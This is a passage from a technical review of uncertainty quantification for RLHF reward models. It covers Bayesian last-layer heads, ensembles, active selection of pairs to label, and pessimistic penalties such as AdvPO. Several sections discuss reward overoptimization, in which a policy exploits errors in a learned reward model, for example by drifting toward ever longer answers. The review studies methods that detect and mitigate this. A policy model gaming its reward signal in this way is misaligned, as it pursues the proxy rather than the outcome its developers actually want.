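With α = 0, the score is the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, and accuracy has no direct effect. With α = 1, it is simply the confident-true rate minus the confident-false rate. The researchers chose α = 0.2 as a compromise. Here are three invented models, each tested on 1,000 pairs:

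| Model | Confident, right | Unconfident, right | Confident, wrong | Unconfident, wrong | RS₀ | RS₀.₂ | RS₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, useful error bars | 400 | 400 | 40 | 160 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 80% accurate, no error bars | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 90% accurate, no error bars | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The first model's error bars are informative, since its confident predictions are right 91% of the time and its unconfident ones 71%. Yet removing the error bars, so that every prediction counts as confident, raises RS₀.₂ from 0.37 to 0.40. At 80% accuracy, a confident mistake lowers the score 2.3 times as much as a confident success raises it, so counting more predictions as confident improves the score whenever more than 70% of them are right. The unconfident predictions are slightly above that threshold.

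Accuracy alone also changes the score substantially. Without error bars, RS₀.₂ is 0.24 at 70% accuracy, 0.40 at 80% and 0.62 at 90%. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a method's uncertainty is useful. To show that, one would have to compare it with the score the same predictions would get without error bars. The researchers chose a smaller α partly because RS₁ reduces to a measure of accuracy when the uncertainty is zero, but α = 0.2 only weakens the dependence on accuracy.

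### Two kinds of calibration

For predictions, the benchmark uses the ordinary calibration error. To compute it, the benchmark groups pairs with similar predicted probabilities and averages the gaps between each group's average prediction and its actual win rate, weighted by group size.

The bound calibration error does the same for the upper and lower bounds on the probability, but counts only violations. If 75% of a group wins, an upper bound of 70% has an error of 0.05, while upper bounds of 80% and 100% both have an error of 0. A method can therefore get an error of 0 by making every interval very wide. The ranking score counteracts this, because very wide intervals overlap and leave no confident predictions.

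The researchers used both measures to choose hyperparameters. On about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, they rejected settings with a calibration error above 0.05 for predictions or 0.01 for bounds, then picked the remaining setting with the highest RS₀.₂. A model without error bars could pass this filter. Its bound error is half its prediction error, because each pair enters the calculation in both orders, so it would pass with a prediction error of up to 0.02.

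### Results

The linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but trailed the small-network ensemble on UltraFeedback, so the researchers don't recommend one method for every case. Their clearest finding is that both methods with frozen embeddings did much better on Skywork features than on generic Qwen3 features. On the generic models, they scored below the adapter ensemble and the dropout method, which can both change the features during training.

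Together, these findings limit what "most settings" can mean. Ten base models and three training sets make 30 combinations, but the adapter and dropout methods ran only on the 18 that use models with up to 4 billion weights. In the other 12, the linear head was compared only with the small-network ensemble. The evidence that the linear head can outperform all three methods must come mostly from the Skywork models.

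Gains in the ranking score diminished as models grew. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, because the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. The scoring formula may also contribute, because it penalizes each confident mistake 29% more at 90% accuracy than at 80%. A more accurate model therefore has to make fewer confident mistakes to get full credit for its accuracy.

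Calibration differed little between methods. On RewardBench, the prediction error typically stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. These limits are respectively two and four times those used in tuning, so the good calibration on held-out UltraFeedback pairs only partly carried over. The largest failure was a sharp rise in the bound error for the small-network ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Small base models tended to predict probabilities close to 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%.

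### What the results imply about features

The weak results on generic embeddings could mean that the reward isn't linear in those embeddings, or that the embeddings don't contain enough accessible information about what annotators prefer. The small networks can represent nonlinear rewards, but they also fell behind the methods that change the features, which suggests that nonlinearity is not the main problem. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the networks are small and trained for only one pass over the data.

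Skywork embeddings suit a linear head because their developers trained them for use with one. Training on the 26 million earlier pairs shaped the features so that a weighted sum could predict preferences, and the new head only has to find suitable weights. Most of the learning happens before Bayesian inference begins, so a good score here doesn't mean that the error bars account for mistakes in the features.

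The results for the Skywork preference dataset need extra caution, because the 26 million pairs used to train the features may include some of Skywork's 77,000 pairs. If so, the head would reuse labels that the features were already trained on.

A developer who wants an error bar that takes little compute is better off starting from an existing reward model than from a generic language model. The researchers point out that most earlier work started from the latter. Some published comparisons may therefore have underrated heads on frozen features.

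The exception on UltraFeedback is harder to interpret. The small networks' extra flexibility may suit those labels. Tuning may also have contributed, because it all took place on UltraFeedback and covered 27 combinations of settings for the small networks but only nine for the linear head.

### Choices that could change the ranking

The benchmark tested only one version of the Bayesian head. Its unweighted curvature matrix and its separate intervals for each response's reward distort the error bars in opposite directions, and may not affect all methods equally. The ensembles can use a penalty that pulls rewards toward zero, which reduces disagreement about features that both responses share, but the linear head has no such penalty on its posterior. The linear head might score higher or lower with intervals for the margin between the two rewards.

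An appendix to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has a formula that extends this idea from pairs to groups of responses. It starts from the same kind of Laplace posterior, then computes the standard deviation of a response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt:

√[(z − z̄)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z̄)],

where z̄ is the group's average embedding. In the earlier cooking example, the first response's reward has a standard deviation of 3.05, but its advantage in a group of two has one of only 0.26. The software for *RewardUQ* returns just a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for each response. A user can't recover this quantity from those three numbers, because they don't include the covariance between responses.

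The width of the intervals also depends on the multiplier β, which the researchers set to 0.5 for the linear head and 2 for the small networks and dropout. If the linear head and the small-network ensemble both gave each response in a pair a standard deviation of 0.5, a prediction would count as confident with a reward gap above 0.5 for the linear head and above 2 for the ensemble. Different methods may need different multipliers, but the tuning search did not include β, so the ranking reflects these fixed values as well as the methods.

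The learning-rate search may have been too narrow. The best rate for the linear head was 0.001, the lowest value the researchers tried, for five of the six generic models and 0.1, the highest, for all four Skywork models. The best rates for the small networks were also at the top of their range.

A more direct test would avoid the cutoff by sorting pairs by the size of the predicted margin divided by its standard deviation, then measuring how accuracy rises as the least certain pairs are removed. The baseline would sort by the size of the predicted margin alone. If the two curves coincided, the posterior would add nothing to an ordinary reward model for this purpose.

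RewardUQ also leaves out reinforcement learning, so that the details of policy training don't obscure differences between the uncertainty estimates. But a method could rank the pairs in a fixed test set well and still assign wrong rewards with high confidence to the responses a policy produces when it is trained to maximize reward.

### Related comparisons

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a related project involving some of the same researchers, uses uncertainty estimates to help collect preference data. It gets them from an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model, not a Bayesian linear head, and leaves tests of other uncertainty estimates to future work. Duan and colleagues compared their random last layer with an ensemble, but only on reward accuracy.

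In a rival approach, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) judge intervals by whether they contain a target share of the observed rewards, such as 90%. Their paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of a response's numerical reward, then uses held-out responses to make the intervals wide enough to meet the target. This procedure, conformal prediction, guarantees the target share on average if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

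The guarantee is attractive because it doesn't depend on a Gaussian posterior. But comparisons don't provide numerical rewards, so a developer with only pairwise labels can't check coverage this way. The interval also includes randomness in the observed rewards, so its width combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

The closest outside evidence for a last-layer posterior comes from the reward model that Xu and colleagues built to decide when to consult a stronger judge. It uses the weighted curvature and predicts margins directly, so it avoids two of RewardUQ's simplifications. When they divided the test pairs into ten equal groups by uncertainty, accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. The correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, but with thousands of pairs even a modest correlation can produce such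 values. Average uncertainty was also higher on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2, the source of the training data. Epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, but the experiment did not include an ensemble for comparison.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared an ensemble with a last-layer Laplace posterior on how closely uncertainty tracked a robot's rate of success. The ensemble of two separately trained networks did much better than one network paired with a second copy drawn from the posterior. The Laplace fit also took about five hours per trained model on one graphics card, longer than training the ensemble. This result is weak evidence about reward heads, because the posterior had only a diagonal covariance. A reward head also has a single output and can reuse stored embeddings, so its full covariance takes far less computation.

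## Experiments in which the uncertainty steers labelling, selection or policy training

Methods that use reward uncertainty to choose comparisons, select responses or train policies beat their baselines in most experiments, but they usually differ from those baselines in other ways too. The experiments that come closest to changing one component at a time suggest that the rule for using the uncertainty matters at least as much as the posterior it is computed from.

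### Choosing a batch by its determinant

Annotators usually label pairs in batches, so a developer has to choose many pairs at once. Shen and colleagues score a whole batch by the determinant

det Σ wᵢδᵢδᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the pairs in the batch and wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the curvature weight from the Laplace approximation. Statisticians call a batch that maximizes this determinant D-optimal. The volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the head's weights is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant, so a D-optimal batch makes that volume as small as possible. For a Gaussian posterior, this is the same as minimizing its entropy.

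For a single new pair, the label multiplies det H by 1 + wδᵀH⁻¹δ, where H is the precision matrix from earlier labels. The pair's score is therefore the variance of its margin times its weight w. In the earlier example, the two head weights are 0.78 ± 0.53 and 0 ± 1. A pair with δ = (6, 1) has a margin variance of 11, but the model already predicts a 99% chance of a win, so w is only 0.009 and the determinant grows by 10%. A pair with δ = (0, 1) has a margin variance of 1, but w is 0.25, so the determinant grows by 25%. The rule therefore picks the second pair, while Active Preference Optimization, which uses only the variance, would pick the first.

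Maximizing the determinant also reduces repetition within a batch. Suppose H starts as the identity matrix, and each label adds 1 to the precision of one of two weights. Two labels for the same weight give a determinant of 3 × 1 = 3, while one label for each weight gives 2 × 2 = 4.

Finding the exact best 500 pairs among 20,000 candidates is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues imagine labelling every candidate and calculate how much the determinant would change if any one pair counted slightly less. They keep the pairs with the largest effect, or sample pairs in proportion to it. This favours directions that are rare among the candidates. However, it scores each pair separately, so two identical pairs get the same score and can both end up in the batch.

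### Eight selection rules on two datasets

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for selecting pairs to label on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. A network with three hidden layers computed rewards from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or LLaMA3-8B embeddings, and the D-optimal rule used the network's last hidden layer as its features. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, selected 125 to 1,000 pairs, labelled them with an existing "golden" reward model, and retrained the whole network.

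Each reward model ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 new prompts. It was scored on how well its ranking matched the golden model's and on the golden reward of the response it ranked highest. D-optimal selection did best on both measures, with less variation across five random seeds. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved the results further.

One of the losing rules maximized the determinant without the weights wᵢ, so it chose varied pairs even if their outcomes were predictable. Another chose the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 50%, regardless of how much their embeddings differed. Their worse results suggest that the variety of the pairs and the uncertainty of their outcomes both matter. The weights that several practical methods drop to save computation are therefore useful for choosing labels as well as for setting the width of error bars.

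The posterior's contribution is less clear. Shen and colleagues tested two D-optimal rules. The past-aware version adds the information from earlier labels, which makes its matrix the precision of a Laplace posterior. The plain version uses only the candidate pairs, so after the twelve comparisons in the worked example it would treat both features as equally unexplored. They report that both versions beat the other rules, and they don't single out the past-aware one. Much of the benefit may therefore come from spreading each batch over varied, evenly matched pairs, which requires a fitted reward model but no record of which directions earlier labels covered.

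Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved all the rules, the 50% rule most. This fits the earlier point about features shared by two responses to the same prompt.

D-optimality treats uncertainty about every direction of θ as equally important, although some directions may never affect which response a policy prefers. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) instead chooses comparisons for their effect on the final model's performance. It cites classical work showing that the best set of comparisons can depend strongly on the unknown rewards. A developer therefore has to choose each batch using the current reward estimates, which are least reliable at the start.

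### A Laplace posterior on a small reward model

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, by Cercola and colleagues, uses a last-layer posterior more directly. The experiment derives both the policy and the reward model from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. For each prompt, the method picks the response with the highest reward under a draw from the posterior, then looks for a rival. One score favors rivals that the model expects to win often. Another favors rivals whose chance of beating the first response is most uncertain. After putting both scores on the same scale, the method maximizes

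α × (strength score) + (1 − α) × (uncertainty score).

At α = 0 the choice of rival is purely exploratory, and at α = 1 it does not depend on the uncertainty score. The baseline picks two responses at random. PairRM, an existing reward model, provides the preference labels in place of a human annotator. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons. The results for 1,400 labels include standard deviations over three runs, while those for 3,500 labels come from a single run.

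| Selection rule | 1,400 labels | 3,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.561 ± 0.022 | 0.549 |
| α = 0 | 0.596 ± 0.001 | 0.587 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.585 ± 0.008 | 0.589 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.597 ± 0.014 | 0.616 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.577 ± 0.026 | 0.615 |
| α = 1 | 0.593 ± 0.001 | 0.635 |

Every setting beat random selection, but the results are noisy. With 500 test comparisons, the choice of test pairs alone gives a standard error of about 0.022, which is more than the difference between any two values of α at 1,400 labels. Random selection was also less accurate with 3,500 labels than with 1,400. The largest advantage over random selection, 0.086, is too big to attribute to the choice of test pairs, but it comes from one run, so how much it would change with another random seed is unknown.

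The least exploratory setting performed best at 3,500 labels. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration becomes less useful as the model grows more certain. If so, the experiment provides little support for seeking out uncertain pairs at that stage. At α = 1, the posterior serves mainly to supply the random draw that picks the first response. The experiment did not test using the fitted weights instead of a draw, so the gain could come simply from comparing strong responses with each other.

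The Laplace posterior also leaves out the uncertainty in nearly all the weights fitted to the labels. The method is described with a frozen language model below the head, but the experiment used the same few thousand labels to update the last two layers, about 6 million weights in total.

Cercola and colleagues also tested their method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimization problem with a narrow, curved valley. Over 38 runs in two dimensions, the method found the optimum with the fewest comparisons when α = 0.5. This is better evidence for mixing the two scores, but the problem is far simpler than judging text.

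### The same uncertainty under different selection rules

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, by Melikidze and colleagues, separates the selection rule from the uncertainty more clearly, because several of its rules use the same kind of ensemble. Thirty language models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each prompt. A selection rule picked two of the answers, and a large language model judged which was better. Melikidze and colleagues then used the resulting data to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model, averaged across four benchmarks in the policy column and measured on RewardBench 2 in the reward column.

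| Selection rule | Uses the ensemble | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | No | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | Yes | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Best response under each of two posterior draws | Yes | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best and worst response under posterior draws | Yes | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap between two responses | Yes | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst response according to the judge | No | +0.111 | +0.318 |

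Differences below 0.008 for policies or 0.02 for reward models could be due to chance. The Thompson sampling rule from the bandit algorithm described earlier, which pairs the best responses under two draws, did worse than random selection on both measures. Replacing one of the two best responses with the worst made it one of the strongest rules. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either large-gap rule also beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

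The two Thompson sampling rules have different purposes. The original rule is designed to show users good responses, so it often compares two strong answers. Melikidze and colleagues argue that DPO learns more from a strong answer paired with a weak one, because the label is less noisy and the contrast is clearer. The advantage of such pairs partly depends on the training algorithm, since random pairs did relatively better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO.

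Having the judge score all thirty responses and pairing the best with the worst worked nearly as well, without an ensemble. The reward model may therefore help mainly by predicting which responses are good and bad, so that the judge does not have to score them all. Melikidze and colleagues did not test choosing the pair with the largest gap in mean reward while ignoring the ensemble's disagreement, so it is unknown how much the uncertainty adds.

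Shen and colleagues tested the rule of choosing the largest predicted gap, and it performed worse than D-optimal selection. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The gap rule may suit Melikidze's candidates better because the thirty models vary so much in quality and because a language-model judge may be unreliable on close pairs. Shen and colleagues also did not train a policy on the selected pairs, whereas DPO learns directly from such pairs.

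### Labelling at larger scale

Asghari and colleagues tested uncertainty-guided labelling on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with up to 200,000 training prompts. The current policy wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and the researchers requested a label for the pair whose predicted win probability varied most across the 100 heads. In one example, the task was to identify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The rule selected "positive" and "Neutral", and rated "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair.

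With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one trained offline on 200,000. But the offline method collects all its responses from the initial policy, so part of this tenfold reduction in labels comes from updating the policy as labels arrive. A fairer baseline is the online version, which updates the policy in much the same way but picks two of the sixteen responses at random. This baseline also did much better than offline training, and uncertainty-guided selection improved on it. The projected thousandfold reduction at one million labels is extrapolated from fitted curves.

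A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and judged the final policies. Its labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the experiment did not cover annotators who disagree in more complicated ways.

Choosing the most uncertain pair helped in Asghari and colleagues' study but led to worse policies in Melikidze and colleagues' study. A likely reason is that Asghari's labels train a reward model, which then scores many new responses, so the best labels are the ones that improve it. Melikidze's reward-model results are compatible with this explanation, because selecting the most uncertain pairs scored slightly higher than selecting random ones, though the difference was within the margin of error. Neither study used a Bayesian linear head, so its performance at this scale is unknown.

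### Penalties in best-of-n selection

When the policy is fixed, a developer can use the uncertainty to lower the scores of doubtful responses before picking the best one. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, by Yang and colleagues, tested two penalties:

r − k√v and r − kv,

where r is the fitted reward, v its posterior variance and k a constant. Because the posterior covers LoRA weights, v = gᵀSg, where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to those weights and S is their covariance. Two responses with the same final embedding can therefore have different variances.

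The reward model had 70 million weights, and the policy had 1.4 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates human feedback, supplied the gold reward. The policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, enough to test best-of-n selection up to a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n ≈ 8.4. Without a penalty, the gold reward eventually fell as n grew. Either penalty improved the gold reward considerably. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, especially at low divergence.

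Whether the penalty uses variance or standard deviation could explain a small difference like this. In the earlier cooking example, the responses have variances of 9.28 and 9, so a variance penalty lowers the first response's score by 0.28k relative to the second's. Their standard deviations are 3.05 and 3, so a standard-deviation penalty lowers it by 0.05k. With a standard-deviation penalty, the uncertainty that the responses share makes the difference between their penalties much smaller.

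An ensemble without a penalty also did significantly better than the single reward model, and applying the Laplace method to every member improved the ensemble further. The formula for the combined method averages the members' rewards and assumes their errors are independent, so it leaves out the disagreement between members, which is the usual reason for training an ensemble. For example, five members with a variance of 1 each would have a combined variance of 0.2, even if their mean rewards were far apart.

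The experiment didn't test a posterior over the head alone, so it can't show whether the deeper weights were worth including. The reported results also don't test the advantage in reinforcement learning claimed in the conclusion, because they are all for best-of-n selection.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same kind of rule, subtracting λ times an uncertainty estimate from the reward. It compares selection by reward alone, by pessimism alone and by both together on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A Bayesian head needs the same comparison, because an uncertainty estimate could improve selection by rejecting unusual text even if it does not measure errors in the reward.

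### How strong the penalty should be

Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty strength from the KL coefficient β, which already controls how far training can move the policy. They imagine an adversary who may replace the posterior p of a response's reward with any other distribution Q, but must pay β times KL(Q ‖ p). The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

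For a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance v, the adversary's best choice is to lower the mean by v/β and leave the width unchanged. This costs v/(2β), so the net result is

μ − v/(2β).

This is the variance penalty of Yang and colleagues with k = 1/(2β). At β = 0.05, k is 10, so the penalty is 2.5 points for a response with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.1 points for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rule approaches the mean reward as β grows and, for an ensemble, the lowest member's reward as β shrinks to zero.

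The formula requires an accurate posterior because if the standard deviation is half as large as it should be, the penalty is only a quarter of what it should be. Dropping the curvature weights can cause an error of this size where data are plentiful. One advantage of a Bayesian head over a small ensemble is that it calculates the variance directly. A variance estimated from five ensemble members has a typical error of about 71%.

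However, the value of k depends on a convention. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's coefficient equal to the policy's for simplicity, and acknowledge that the two can differ. They also show that another derivation, which averages e^(r/β) over the posterior, gives μ + v/(2β) and so rewards uncertainty. The size and sign of the adjustment therefore depend on these choices as well as on the posterior.

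If the posterior were correct, a developer who cared only about the expected true reward would need no penalty, because choosing the response with the highest posterior mean would be the best policy for any n. When the gold reward falls under heavy selection, as it did for Yang and colleagues, the likely cause is an error in the features, the prior or the model of the labels. A penalty can compensate for such errors, but its best strength depends on how wrong the model is, which the posterior variance doesn't measure.

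### AdvPO and the worst case over a shared head

Zhang and colleagues applied pessimism to reinforcement learning in a method called Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO). It starts from a bound on the error of the learned reward. If r*(x,y) is the true reward, then with high probability

|r*(x,y) − θ̂ᵀz| ≤ b √(zᵀM⁻¹z) + constant,

where M = λI + Σzzᵀ is the matrix of single embeddings discussed earlier, and b sets the confidence level.

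The proof assumes an infinitely wide network whose neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite. The true reward is then a linear function of the learned embedding plus a bounded remainder from the earlier layers. The rest of the proof uses a confidence ellipsoid around θ̂, as in the bandit analyses. When they compare responses, Zhang and colleagues drop the constant that covers the remainder from the earlier layers, so the practical estimate contains no uncertainty about the features.

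Using single embeddings also creates a gap in the proof, which bounds the distance between the true and fitted heads by the difference in their predicted probabilities. If the heads differ only in the weight of a feature that has the same value for both responses in every pair, they predict the same probabilities, but the distance measured by M is not zero. The result that Zhang and colleagues build on would apply if each response had its own label, but comparisons require a matrix of embedding differences.

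AdvPO then trains the policy against the worst head in the ellipsoid. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of reference responses, such as answers that annotators preferred. The worst head lowers the policy's average advantage over the references from θ̂ᵀg to

θ̂ᵀg − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

It does so by moving the weights from θ̂ in the direction −M⁻¹g. AdvPO therefore trains the policy at each step with an ordinary linear reward whose weights have shifted against the policy's recent drift.

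The usual alternative penalizes each response by its own uncertainty, which is equivalent to choosing the worst head separately for each response. For example, suppose M is the identity matrix, b = 1, and two equally common responses differ from their references by (1, 2) and (1, −2). Penalizing them separately gives each a penalty of √5 ≈ 2.24. AdvPO penalizes their average difference, (1, 0), so its penalty is 1. This is smaller because AdvPO uses one head for both responses, and changing that head's weight on the second feature to lower one score would raise the other.

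Zhang and colleagues prove that for the same b, AdvPO's penalty is never larger than the average of the separate penalties. This alone does not make AdvPO better, since developers already tune b and could reduce it to get a smaller penalty. The more important difference is what each method penalizes. AdvPO penalizes a consistent drift, such as ever longer answers, but it can miss errors that cancel on average, as when a policy exploits a feature in one direction on coding prompts and in the opposite direction on poems.

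### Does the uncertainty signal overoptimization?

Zhang and colleagues first tested the uncertainty estimate with 13-billion-parameter gold reward models, and a policy and a learned reward model of 7 billion parameters each. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They removed the KL penalty to provoke overoptimization. As PPO training continued, the gap between the learned and gold rewards grew, and so did the last-layer uncertainty. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on TL;DR, and using five models did not fix this.

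The smaller models in those ensembles may have learned the preferences less well, as Zhang and colleagues note. They tested an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, but claim no advantage for their method over it. A more basic concern is that the gap and the uncertainty both grow as training moves the policy away from its starting point. Any measure of distance from that point would tend to rise with the gap, even if it couldn't identify which responses had wrong rewards.

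In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compared their uncertainty estimate with that of a Bayesian model on the same last-layer embeddings. The two behaved similarly on the dialogue data. On TL;DR, the Bayesian uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the learned and gold rewards still agreed. The researchers therefore preferred their own estimate and left Bayesian methods to future work.

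This is weak evidence against a Bayesian last layer. If the Bayesian model is linear and uses the same data, its variance is s²zᵀ(s²I + Σzzᵀ)⁻¹z, where s² is the noise variance. With λ = s², this is the square of Zhang's estimate up to a constant factor, so the difference must come from the settings. The Bayesian model used only 2,000 training examples, and the paper doesn't specify whether it was linear or used a Gaussian kernel. A linear model with 4,096 features and 2,000 examples remains as uncertain as its prior in at least 2,096 directions. Also, high uncertainty about a prediction isn't a mistake just because the prediction turns out to be right.

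### What improved the policies

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed. When the two verdicts conflicted or GPT-4 declared a tie, three people decided by majority vote. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 TL;DR posts. "Separate penalties" means PPO with a last-layer penalty for each response.

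| Comparison | Dialogue | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties against PPO | +6.5 | +20 |
| Separate penalties against the 3B ensemble | +8.5 | +38 |
| AdvPO against PPO | +11 | +57 |
| AdvPO against separate penalties | +11.5 | +37 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | +10.5 | +16 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | +6 | +57 |

With so few prompts, a difference of less than about 11 points on the dialogue data or 18 on TL;DR could easily be due to chance. Comparing separate penalties with PPO is the most direct test of the uncertainty estimate, because both use the same kind of reward model and neither uses reference responses. Separate penalties give a modest gain over PPO that is clear only on TL;DR.

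The reference responses explain much of AdvPO's larger advantage. Once ordinary PPO also had them, AdvPO's lead on TL;DR fell from 57 points to 16. Without them, AdvPO did 57 points worse, a drop as large as its whole lead over PPO. This fits Zhang and colleagues' description of the references as high in quality on TL;DR and variable on the dialogue data. In the simulated test, the gold reward eventually fell under PPO but stayed high under AdvPO. That comparison has the same problem, because AdvPO received reference responses and the PPO baseline did not.

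Zhang and colleagues also chose the final checkpoints differently. For PPO, they kept the one with the highest learned reward on validation prompts, which is risky when the policy is exploiting the learned reward. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. Some of AdvPO's advantage could therefore come from choosing a better checkpoint, and a developer could use the uncertainty to do that without changing the training objective.

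A later paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), derives a similar penalty. It also considers the worst possible head, but replaces M with Σ_sft, the covariance of embeddings from the policy before reinforcement learning. The penalty is √(zᵀΣ_sft⁻¹z), and the paper adds a reference vector to better capture deviations from the initial policy's responses. The penalty measures how unusual a response is for that policy. Because Σ_sft doesn't use preference labels, labelling more pairs would not shrink the penalty, so it isn't epistemic uncertainty about the head.

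A decisive test of a Bayesian head in policy training would compare a penalty based on the posterior variance of the margin with one based on a label-free distance. Both arms would use the same reward model, reference responses and checkpoint rule, with the penalty strength tuned separately for each. None of the policy experiments described here makes this comparison. Duan and colleagues, for example, changed the reward model's features along with its head.
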